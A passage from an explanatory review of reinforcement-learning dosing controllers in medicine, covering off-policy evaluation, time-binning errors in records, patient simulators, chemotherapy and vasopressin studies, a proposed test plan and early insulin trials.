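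That figure covers only limits on the doses themselves. Propofol could not exceed 100 µg/kg/min or ketamine 20, and neither rate could change too quickly. The program enforced these limits by *clipping*, or replacing any value above the limit with the limit. For example, it would reduce a propofol dose of 130 µg/kg/min to 100. A policy that chose doses at random would therefore also have had zero violations.

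Clipping is a sensible safeguard for the same reason that masking is a sensible way to enforce a treatment budget, but it doesn't mean the patient is safe. In Yuan and colleagues' results, 2.1 percent of the controller's actions were still unsafe. Predicted mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg, their threshold for low pressure, 14.2 percent of the time. That was better than the 18.4 percent for a policy that imitated clinicians, but slightly worse than the 13.8 percent for the version with the 4.2 percent violation rate.

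The blood pressures are also predictions. Yuan and colleagues ran each policy in a patient model learned from the records, so the model's errors affect every result. The records also favor ketamine. Patients who received it had lower levels of an inflammation marker beforehand (12.8 mg/L against 15.1), and 6.9 percent of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1 percent of those on propofol alone. Yuan and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but acknowledge that doctors may have chosen ketamine for patients who seemed more stable in ways the records don't show.

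Missing tests add to the uncertainty. On average, 48 percent of laboratory values were missing, and doctors ordered the inflammation tests when they suspected a problem. The controller made no recommendation in 7.3 percent of decisions because the data were too sparse or the estimates too uncertain. Withholding recommendations is probably a more useful safety feature than the zero, since it leaves the decision to a clinician when the controller is most likely to be wrong.

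### Reweighting the records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have done from records of other people's decisions. *Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. The weight of a patient with $T$ decisions is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment and $\beta$ is the clinicians'. The average of the weighted outcomes estimates the new policy's result. It is correct on average if the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if clinicians sometimes chose each treatment that the new policy would choose.

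The difficulty is the multiplication. Suppose the new policy always picks one particular dose, and clinicians pick the same dose half the time at each of 10 decisions. The chance that a record matches throughout is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

Each matching patient gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets zero. Of 20,000 patients, only about 20 contribute to the estimate. If 20 percent of matching patients die, a rough 95 percent interval for the estimated mortality runs from about 2 to 38 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a very good policy from a very bad one.

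| Agreement at each decision | Matching records after 10 decisions | After 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 565 | 33 |
| 90% | 6,974 | 3,002 |

*Expected number of fully matching records among 20,000 patients, if agreement at each decision is independent.*

A four-hour schedule produces 18 decisions in 72 hours, as in the OGSRL experiment. At OGSRL's 54.9 percent agreement with clinicians, the same calculation gives fewer than one stay among all 18,923 in which all 18 decisions match. Agreement in real records tends to cluster in certain patients, so the true number could be higher.

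Small differences in timing make matches rarer. If the controller gives an eye injection in week 7 and the doctor gave it in week 8, the record doesn't match in either week, although the two plans are almost the same.

One way to steady the estimate is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. This stops a few large weights from inflating the total but introduces a small bias. Researchers must also estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) used a model that imitates the clinicians and mixed in 5 percent random choice so that no treatment had a probability of zero.

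None of this creates data that isn't there. The *effective sample size* measures how much is left:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Twenty patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 20. If one of them has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 7. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, found an effective sample size of 0.21 percent of patients, which ruled out importance weighting despite the size of the registry.

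### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for complete matches by learning from one step at a time. It resembles Q-learning, except that it uses the dose the new policy would choose next instead of the dose with the highest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose a recorded patient received 4 units of insulin, the reward was 0, and the next decision came one step later. At that decision, the new policy would give 2 units, which has an estimated value of 12, but 6 units has the highest estimate, 14. With $\gamma = 0.99$, fitted Q-evaluation uses the estimate for the policy's dose and moves the estimate for the first injection toward $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$, while Q-learning would use the highest estimate and move it toward $0.99 \times 14 = 13.86$. After many updates of fitted Q-evaluation, the estimates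 at patients' starting states give the policy's predicted value.

Fitted Q-evaluation can use every recorded step, even if the patient's later treatment was completely different from what the evaluated policy would have chosen. However, its accuracy depends on how well the network estimates the value of treatments that clinicians seldom gave. *Doubly robust* methods add importance weights, which can correct some of the network's errors but also make the estimates less stable.

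These methods can rank the same policy very differently. Among ten policies, the Constraint Transformer's had the best score under weighted importance sampling and the worst under a doubly robust estimate. Always giving the maximum dose had the second-best doubly robust score.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends reporting several estimates together with the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between estimates is only partly reassuring. In the anaesthesia study, the controller scored 24 to 29 percent better than imitating clinicians under four estimation methods, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that it really was better. But all four methods used the same records, so if healthier patients received ketamine, all four estimates would be biased in the same direction.

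The stroke study shows how convincing such an error can look. With a standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation found a small, barely significant improvement over clinicians (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward lowered the p-value to 0.0002. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* attributes this kind of result to confounding. Taking the trained controller's own estimates at face value would have been even more misleading, because they were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted Q-evaluation results.

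The AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis controller, had similar problems. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a later analysis found that the controller's apparent advantage over doctors came partly from the evaluation procedure. The controller's recommendations also changed depending on how the researchers had grouped patients' conditions.

### How grouping by the clock changes the records

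OGSRL and the Constraint Transformer both grouped records into four-hour steps, as many studies do. Frost and colleagues measured how such grouping affects real insulin records.

Suppose a patient's glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL all morning. At 1 p.m. it reaches 250, and at 1:14 a nurse raises the insulin rate. A program that groups the data into four-hour windows must match glucose readings to insulin decisions. If it averages both over the same window, the glucose average includes readings taken after the nurse raised the rate, which could not have influenced that decision. The recommended solution is to pair each window's insulin with the glucose readings from the previous window.

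In the grouped record, this patient's insulin increase between noon and 4 p.m. follows an average glucose of 120. The reading of 250 goes into the average for that same period, which the program treats as the result of the insulin. The nurse therefore appears to have raised insulin when glucose was normal, and glucose appears to have risen afterward. A controller trained on many such records could learn that insulin raises glucose.

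Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They found 39,342 cases in which a high reading came before an increase in insulin, typically by 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading came before a reduction or stop, typically by 8 minutes. Even with one-hour windows, more than 70 percent of these pairs fell within a single window and so came out in the wrong order, and wider windows reversed more of them. This fits a simple calculation, in which two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same one-hour window about 77 percent of the time and within the same four-hour window about 94 percent of the time.

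Averaging also hid dangerous readings. A glucose of 60 followed by one of 180 gives a harmless-looking average of 120.

The third effect, that grouping merges separate decisions into one, matters most for a limit on the number of treatments. Suppose a nurse sets the insulin rate to 2 units an hour at noon, 6 at 1 p.m. and 3 at 2 p.m. The grouped record for noon to 4 p.m. contains a single decision to give the average, 3.5 units an hour, a rate the patient never received.

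Records grouped into four-hour windows can show at most six decisions a day. Every patient would therefore appear to stay within a limit of six rate changes a day, including one who needed 18. A controller trained on these records would learn that six changes achieve what actually took 18, and an evaluation on the same records couldn't reveal the error. Two 4-unit injections in one window, if added together, would look like one 8-unit injection and appear to break a cap of 5 units per dose. Without exact times, it is also impossible to check a minimum interval of less than four hours.

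Splitting the record into ten-minute steps causes the opposite error, because an infusion that runs unchanged for two hours counts as 12 decisions. To learn or check a treatment budget, a program needs the original time of every treatment and a marker for each real decision.

### When the evaluation repeats the error

Real records can't show how a new controller would perform, so Frost and colleagues also ran the experiment on virtual patients described earlier. A simulated clinician, deliberately trained to be competent but imperfect, produced 10 million steps of data. The researchers used this data to train three controllers: one imitated the clinician, one used conservative Q-learning, and one used implicit Q-learning, another method designed for stored records. They trained each controller 50 times and tested it on virtual patients who weren't in the training data.

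With the original timings, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Two-hour grouping removed this advantage, and four-hour grouping left all three controllers worse than the clinician. Only the controllers trained on ungrouped data consistently both increased time in range and reduced the number of episodes that ended early because of extreme glucose.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem, and on grouped data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the controllers achieved. This is probably because the controllers had learned to exploit patterns that existed only in the grouped records, and the evaluation, which used records with the same false patterns, rated those choices highly. A hospital relying on such a score could start a trial of a controller that performs worse than its own staff.

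With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate for both Q-learning methods. They would probably be less accurate with hospital data. The simulated clinician based its doses only on information in the dataset, so there was no hidden confounding, and few hospitals could supply 10 million steps of data.

The size of the harm may also differ in practice. Decision times in the simulation were random, whereas a real nurse responds sooner when a patient gets worse. The controllers also received only a few measurements, so they may have been unusually sensitive to lost detail. But the reversed order and merged decisions in the Boston records don't depend on the simulation. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies, 45 of which used past records alone to judge their controllers.

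### Vasopressin timing: a stronger design

Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may add a second one, vasopressin. In the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, JAMA), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin.

OVISS avoids several of the problems above. Every hour, its controller decides only whether to start vasopressin, so a record doesn't have to match a long series of doses. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

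| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95 percent interval 15 to 52). In a smaller group of 628 patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so that group alone provides very little evidence.

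Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients whose treatment in a given hour matched the rule with those whose treatment didn't. They weighted the patients to balance recorded differences such as blood pressure and organ failure. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The remaining question is whether something unrecorded explains the difference. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also be more attentive in general, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the result's resistance to such factors with an *E-value*:

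$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

$RR$ is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, it is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio. That gives $RR = \sqrt{1/0.81} = 1.11$ and $E = 1.46$, the value in the study. A hidden factor that made both matching treatment and survival about 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole result. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 could move the interval to include no effect. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

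A high E-value wouldn't have been conclusive either, since the misleading improvement with the intermediate reward in the stroke study had an E-value of 18.37.

Two further checks tested for associations that shouldn't exist. One tested whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. The other tested whether a rule of always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began predicted death. Neither showed a clear association (odds ratios 1.17 and 1.10), but both intervals were wide enough to include a false association as strong as the study's main result.

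The finding also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues grouped the data into two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) question the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Ignoring discounting, 20 reductions would offset the penalty for a death, so the rule might partly be learning to lower norepinephrine.

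Murray and colleagues also think the simpler rules OVISS was compared with were too easy to beat. OVISS did better than starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, but guidelines already suggest starting at 0.25 to 0.5. They propose comparing it with a threshold of 0.25, or with starting six hours after shock begins. If either rule did as well as OVISS, doctors could use it without a controller. They add that pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs rather than when, so they don't contradict OVISS, but they give reason to expect a smaller benefit.

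OVISS gives good grounds for testing earlier vasopressin, but it doesn't establish that following its learned rule would save lives. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that it also doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, tests the timing directly. It randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. This removes the link between how ill patients are and which threshold their hospital uses, although doctors may still depart from the threshold for individual patients. The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so it doesn't test the learned rule, even if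 the results clearly favour starting early.

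## Testing in simulated patients

Unlike stored records, virtual patients let researchers test a controller's own choices, replay a bad day with one detail changed, and look for failures that would be unethical to provoke in a person.

### How researchers build a virtual patient

The traditional way is to write equations for the physiology and give each virtual patient different numbers. Alizade and Hajipour (2026), in *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, use two such equations for each chemotherapy drug:

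$$\frac{dC}{dt} = u - \lambda C, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = C - \beta T$$

Here $u$ is the dose given per day, $C$ is the drug's concentration at the tumour and $T$ is its toxicity. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how fast the drug and its toxicity fade. For cisplatin, $\lambda$ is 0.32 per day, so without new doses the concentration halves in about 2.2 days. A patient who clears the drug slowly would have a smaller $\lambda$.

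Pharmacologists can check numbers like these against measurements, but the equations omit any effect that nobody thought to include. For example, cisplatin can damage the kidneys, which slows the drug's removal from the body, but this model keeps $\lambda$ constant.

The second way adds a neural network, which learns from records what the equations miss:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \underbrace{f(x,u)}_{\text{physiological equations}} + \underbrace{N(x,u)}_{\text{learned correction}}$$

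Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built virtual intensive-care patients, each a network with about 50,000 adjustable parameters fitted to one real patient's stay. The network can capture effects that nobody wrote an equation for, but only if they appear in the record. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that reproduces the recorded course may still be wrong about other treatments, and more records of the same kind can't show whether it is. Training a dosing policy on the model can make such errors matter more, because it favours treatments whose benefits the model overestimates.

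### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best-known virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the University of Virginia and the University of Padova developed for type 1 diabetes. Its equations model how glucose moves from a meal through the gut into the blood, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the liver and muscles. The full version has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), who differ in traits such as weight and insulin sensitivity. Many researchers use a smaller set of 30. The simulator also models sensor errors and the way a pump delivers insulin.

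In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin controllers. Before a first study in people, developers can submit results from virtual patients instead of animals. The FDA still requires trials in patients to show that a controller is safe and effective. The acceptance does not cover simulators of other diseases, such as sepsis or cancer.

Replacing animals with simulated patients made sense partly because a few animals can't represent the variety of human responses to insulin. But the first version of the simulator covered only single meals and kept each person's insulin sensitivity constant. Later versions let sensitivity vary over the day, but testers still have to add events such as an illness or a forgotten injection themselves. Severe hypoglycaemia in many virtual people is enough to show that a controller isn't ready for a real person,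 but its absence doesn't show that the controller is safe, because it may still fail due to something the equations omit.

### MedGym

The sepsis experiment described earlier used a simulator of one patient. MedGym has 770, built from the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. Wang and colleagues divided them into seven groups of 110, and each group into ten clusters of 11 patients whose models predicted similar responses. They held out one patient from each cluster, 70 in all, and compared three kinds of policy on them:

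- An individual policy trained on the test patient's own simulator.
- A cluster policy trained on a model of the ten other patients in the cluster.
- A population policy trained on a model of 100 patients from the whole group.

They then ran all three on the test patient's own simulator for 96 hours, with a budget of 20 interactions. With fixed timing, the controller reassessed the patient every 4.8 hours. With learned timing, it could choose intervals between half an hour and 36 hours. The reward was based on the SOFA score, and lactate counted as safe below 4 mmol/L. These are the results for TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty:

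| Policy | Timing | Average SOFA | SOFA at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Fixed | 6.41 | 5.63 | 97.5% |
| Individual | Learned | 6.20 | 5.87 | 96.0% |
| Cluster | Fixed | 7.23 | 6.61 | 91.5% |
| Cluster | Learned | 7.16 | 6.55 | 88.4% |
| Population | Fixed | 7.96 | 7.34 | 89.2% |
| Population | Learned | 7.45 | 7.28 | 89.4% |

Individual policies had the lowest SOFA scores, followed by cluster policies, but this order didn't hold for every patient. The cluster policy had a lower final SOFA score than the population policy in 71 percent of patients with fixed timing and 66 percent with learned timing.

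Learned timing lowered the average SOFA score in all three comparisons but did not reliably improve safety. With learned timing, simulated patients spent about 1.4 more hours above the lactate limit under individual policies and about three more under cluster policies. Wang and colleagues also tested four other learning methods. Across all five methods and three kinds of policy, learned timing lowered average SOFA in all 15 comparisons but reduced the time with safe lactate in 10 of them. In a smaller test with 15 training patients and 15 test patients, learned timing made the SOFA score worse in 6 of 15 comparisons.

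One possible reason is that the penalty for unsafe lactate applies only at interactions, so a controller that leaves a long gap is not penalized if lactate rises in between. The improvements in SOFA are also small, at 0.07 to 0.51 points in the table, and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once.

The SOFA score can be misleading because its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. A controller can lower the score immediately by giving less vasopressor, whether or not the patient can do without it. As in the one-patient simulator, the measurements do not include blood pressure. Some of the individual policies' advantage could come from learning how little vasopressor each simulated patient tolerates.

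A second version of MedGym, for acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), does include blood pressure. Learned timing raised the share of time at a safe pressure from 77.8 to 96.3 percent for individual policies but lowered it from 76.6 to 61.8 percent for cluster policies. The test had only ten patients, whose synthetic records were generated by a program trained on MIMIC-III.

Wang and colleagues also trained fixed-timing controllers on stored simulated records for ten sepsis patients. A form of conservative Q-learning with an extra penalty for unfamiliar treatments reached a final SOFA score of 5.82 when trained on individual records and about 7 when trained on cluster or population records. Ordinary conservative Q-learning did worse with cluster records (7.57) than with population records (6.98), so more closely matched data didn't always help.

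### Why individual policies are a best case

Wang and colleagues train and test each individual policy on the same model of the patient, which is fitted to the whole stay, including the days the policy will treat. Such a model isn't available when a patient arrives, so they treat these results as an upper bound on what personalisation could achieve. Cluster policies also require the fitted model, to assign each test patient to a cluster.

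For a new patient, only the population policy would be available. It kept lactate safe about 89 percent of the time with either kind of timing.

The Lagrangian penalty also mainly protected the patients a policy was trained on. With fixed timing, adding it to TRPO raised the safe time of individual policies from 93.2 to 97.5 percent. Safe time fell slightly for cluster policies, from 92.2 to 91.5 percent, and for population policies, from 91.2 to 89.2 percent.

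A practical system would have to infer the patient's traits from the first hours of treatment, as the heparin controller did from each clotting test. Researchers could test such a method in MedGym, but the published experiments don't include one.

### Givinostat for a blood disease

The same gap between general and individual policies appears in a simulation of polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Givinostat slows this production, but too high a dose leaves the patient with too few platelets or white cells. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) used Q-learning to choose a daily dose of 50 to 200 mg for each 28-day cycle over eight months. A complete response meant that platelets, white cells and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells)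 were all in range.

The controller could choose any starting dose, but after that it could normally change the dose by only 25 mg at a time. It also had to stop treatment for 14 days after severe toxicity.

De Carlo and colleagues first trained one policy for everyone, using 98 virtual patients. The reward was zero whenever severe toxicity occurred, and the policy learned to give doses that were often too low to work. They then softened the penalty. On ten new sets of 98 virtual patients, the revised policy achieved a complete response in 77 percent of patients, compared with 83 percent for the dosing protocol of a planned clinical trial. It caused severe toxicity in about 40 percent, compared with 14 percent under the protocol. The revised policy started patients on 150 or 200 mg, while the protocol started everyone on 100 mg.

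They also trained a separate policy for each of the original 98 patients:

| Policy | Complete response | Severe toxicity | Median days to stable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 93% | 0% | 47 |
| Learned general policy | 75% | 44% | 99 |
| Clinical protocol | 79% | 12% | 105 |

The individual results depend on the assumptions that the model describes the patient perfectly, its parameters are known from the first day, and blood tests contain no error. Much of the benefit came from choosing the right starting dose, which is the decision a doctor makes with the least information about how the patient will respond.

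The reward for the individual policies also kept the strict penalty for severe toxicity, while the reward for the general policy used the softened one, so personalisation may not explain the whole difference in toxicity.

De Carlo and colleagues suggest updating the patient's model and retraining the policy after each blood test. That would require much faster software, since training the 98 individual policies took 26 days on one computer.

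### Simulated chemotherapy

Alizade and Hajipour simulated lung cancer treatment with cisplatin, docetaxel and irinotecan. Their model divides tumour cells into eight groups according to which of the drugs they resist. Every day for 84 days, the controller chose one of seven doses of each drug. All patients had the same growth and mutation rates, and the number of treatments was not limited.

They used *double Q-learning*, which reduces the overestimation that comes from always taking the highest estimate. If three doses are all worth 10 points but the current estimates are 9, 10 and 12, ordinary Q-learning uses 12. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates. It uses one to pick the dose and the other to estimate that dose's value, so an overestimate in the first table is less likely to affect the value used.

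| Controller | Tumour cells left | Toxicity index |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback controller | 17,583 | 202 |
| Q-learning | 545 | 278 |
| Double Q-learning | 80 | 223 |

The simulated tumour started with about 460 billion cells. Double Q-learning left the fewest cells, but its toxicity was 10 percent higher than the conventional controller's. A tumour one centimetre across has hundreds of millions of cells, so no scan could distinguish 80 remaining cells from 17,583.

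All 80 remaining cells resisted all three drugs. In the model, nothing can kill such cells, and they double about every 70 days, so the controller had delayed the tumour's return but had not cured the patient.

This also casts doubt on the robustness tests. Alizade and Hajipour report that changing the "tumour growth parameter" by up to 50 percent raised the final count by less than 5 percent. Growth 50 percent faster should produce roughly 1.5 times as many resistant cells after 84 days, so the test may have altered the measured tumour size instead. In another test, they added 100 billion cells on day 25 to imitate a sudden worsening, and the controller recovered within two days. The added cells must have been almost entirely sensitive to treatment, because no dose could have removed fully resistant ones.

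The doses are unrealistic too. The cap of 50 mg/m² is daily, but Alizade and Hajipour justify it with guideline doses for a whole cycle, such as 50–75 mg/m² of cisplatin. Under their equations, a patient could receive a steady 12.8 mg/m² of cisplatin a day, or about 269 mg/m² in three weeks, without exceeding the toxicity limit. They present the work as a proof of concept and note that it leaves out treatment cycles, delayed doses and whether patients take their treatment as planned.

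Shiranthika's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2021, but only online since November 2026), used more varied patients. It applies Q-learning to a model of normal, immune and tumour cells and drug concentration, with 15 simulated patients in each of three categories: young people, pregnant women, and elderly people with other illnesses. The categories differ in which doses the controller may choose. Within each category, only the starting cell counts vary, and the model of pregnancy doesn't include a fetus.

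Shiranthika also tested the controller with all the model's parameters lowered by 12 percent or raised by 18 percent (15 percent according to the text). Because the parameters moved together, a faster-growing tumour came with a more effective drug. These two changes partly cancel out, so this is a mild test.

A second part of the thesis trains a controller on the records of 40 patients with advanced colon cancer. Doctors scanned the tumours only every three or four months, so Shiranthika estimated the sizes in between from the scans before and after. The controller therefore learned partly from scans that the doctors had not yet seen when they chose the dose.

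### A test plan

These studies suggest seven tests for a controller with a treatment budget. Each looks for a different kind of failure.

1. Test on held-out patients. The controller should be frozen before it meets them, and the designer shouldn't use them to choose settings. MINT's test had only one virtual patient, and even 70 may be too few. If none of the 70 has a severe event, the true rate could still be as high as 4.2 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent interval), and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299 patients without an event. Some of them should come from a different set of equations, because patients built from the same equations share the same mistakes.

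2. Shift the patient's sensitivity to the drug up and down, for example to double and half the expected value. High sensitivity reveals overdosing. Low sensitivity reveals whether the controller uses up its budget early or leaves the patient undertreated. Testers should change one parameter at a time, then try harmful combinations, such as a fast-growing tumour with a weak drug. Sensitivity should also change partway through treatment, as it can during an infection.

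3. Simulate missed and duplicated doses. If each of eight planned injections has a 5 percent chance of being missed, about a third of patients will miss at least one. A controller that assumes the patient took the dose will overestimate the residual effect and may wait too long to treat again. After an accidental double dose, it will underestimate the residual effect and may also count one treatment instead of two. Masking can't enforce a budget if the count is wrong. Testers should run these cases both with and without telling the controller what happened.

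4. Add measurement error. Wang and colleagues switched off MedGym's sensor noise, and the givinostat simulation had none. Severe toxicity there begins when platelets fall below 75 billion per litre. If the true count is 80 and test errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, about 27 percent of readings will fall below 75 and stop treatment unnecessarily. If the true count is 70, about 24 percent of readings will miss the toxicity. Tests should also include delayed or missing readings and a sensor that always reads too high, since averaging repeated readings doesn't remove a constant error.

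5. Vary the budget from loose to tight. MedGym's sepsis tests used only 20 interactions, so they don't show how the controllers would cope with 12 or 6. Results should get worse gradually as the budget shrinks. If they improve, training probably failed at the larger budget, as seems to have happened with an early version of MINT. The simulation should continue after the last treatment long enough to show what happens to a patient who has none left.

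6. Compare the controller with a simple protocol that has the same budget and the same shield. For sepsis, the protocol should concentrate on the first day. With 20 interactions over 96 hours, a clinician could assess the patient every two hours on the first day and every nine hours after that. Learned timing should beat this schedule to justify its complexity. The givinostat study shows why a realistic comparison matters, because the clinical protocol caused much less severe toxicity than the learned general policy.

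7. Report the worst cases beside the averages. MedGym's individual policies with fixed timing kept lactate safe 97.5 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points across patients. Almost the same figures would result if 67 patients were safe throughout and three were above the limit for about 57 of the 96 hours. Wang and colleagues confirm that a few patients with high starting lactate account for most of the excess. A report should therefore give the results for the worst 5 percent of patients, the number with any severe event and the highest number of treatments anyone received. It should do so for several separately trained controllers, because one training run can fail where others succeed.

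## Trials in patients

Very few learned dosing controllers have been used to treat patients. Frost and colleagues found only three prospective human trials among the 50 offline-learning studies they reviewed. One tested deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, another tested a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery, and the third, the only one involving a drug, tested insulin dosing in a Shanghai hospital. OVISS used the records of almost 14,000 patients but was not used to treat any of them.

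Neither the Shanghai trial nor a smaller insulin trial in Montreal was designed to test a limit on the number of treatments. MINT and the sepsis controller with a cap on interactions have been tested only on simulated patients. The closest evidence from people comes from phone apps that learn when to suggest a walk. Too many suggestions can put people off, but a badly timed one does little harm.

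### Insulin dosing in a Shanghai hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested RL-DITR, a controller that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients. They developed it from the records of 12,981 patients. They trained its dosing policy on a patient model, learned from these records, that predicts glucose at seven points in the day. Training also penalises doses that differ from those clinicians gave.

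Before the trial, they tested the controller in three other ways:

1. An expert panel chose doses for 40 past patients. The controller's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average. Junior doctors differed by 1.46 units, doctors with four to seven years' experience by 1.27 and senior doctors by 0.95.
2. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, experts compared the controller's plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. They preferred the controller's plan about 65 percent of the time.
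3. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the controller's plans at the bedside and decided whether to use them. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5 percent, which was more than the first time.

Wang and colleagues take the rise in adoption as a sign of growing trust. Higher adoption doesn't show that the plans had improved, and doctors who trust a system more may check it less carefully.

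The trial took place in 2022 and had no comparison group. It had 16 patients, each treated for five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose, finger-prick tests | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
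| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, which can lead to ketoacidosis.

These patients would probably have improved without the controller, because they ate standard hospital meals and ward doctors would have adjusted their insulin. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians' own adjustments lower average glucose by about 45 mg/dL, the same fall they later observed with the controller. The result is encouraging for supervised use over a few days, but it doesn't show that the controller doses better than doctors do.

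The doctors' checks may also have made treatment safer. Like the GLUCOSE controller's reward, this reward gives every reading below 70 mg/dL the same score, whereas a doctor reviewing the dose would distinguish a slightly low reading from a dangerously low one.

### Insulin advice for people who inject themselves

Jafar and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal tested reinforcement learning in people with type 1 diabetes and published the trial in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to Veeva's *a learning algorithm for mdi individuals with type 1 diabetes*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the program adjusts background and mealtime insulin for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. The usual mealtime formula doesn't account for either. The program works through a phone app that collects insulin doses, glucose readings and details of meals and exercise. Syfrah, another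 registry copy, lists a target of 15 participants, which is enough to test whether people can use the system but far too few to establish its safety.

Two reviews suggest the field has not moved far beyond this. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning for meals and exercise as an emerging research tool. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), which covers pumps that need no meal announcements, describes two reinforcement learning systems and reports a test of one on virtual patients.

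A larger McGill trial, reported in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), tested a different method. Once a week, a program updates its estimates of each person's insulin needs. It fits a glucose model to the past seven days, finds the doses that would have worked best, and moves the current doses part of the way toward them. It moves them further when its estimates are more certain. The trial is a good model for testing a dosing controller, although the program does not use reinforcement learning.

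The trial randomly assigned 84 adults with type 1 diabetes to the weekly advice or to an app with a standard dose calculator, for 12 weeks. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months. HbA1c fell from 8.6 to 8.1 percent with the advice and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent without it. Adjusted for starting values, the difference was 0.40 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.75). Time in range did not differ between the groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

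Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The advice group had 22 adverse events and the control group had 4. Twelve of the 22 were respiratory infections, which insulin advice is unlikely to cause. Three events in the advice group were serious (hip surgery after a skiing accident, a fracture and a hospital stay for stomach or bowel problems), and the investigators considered none of them related to the study.

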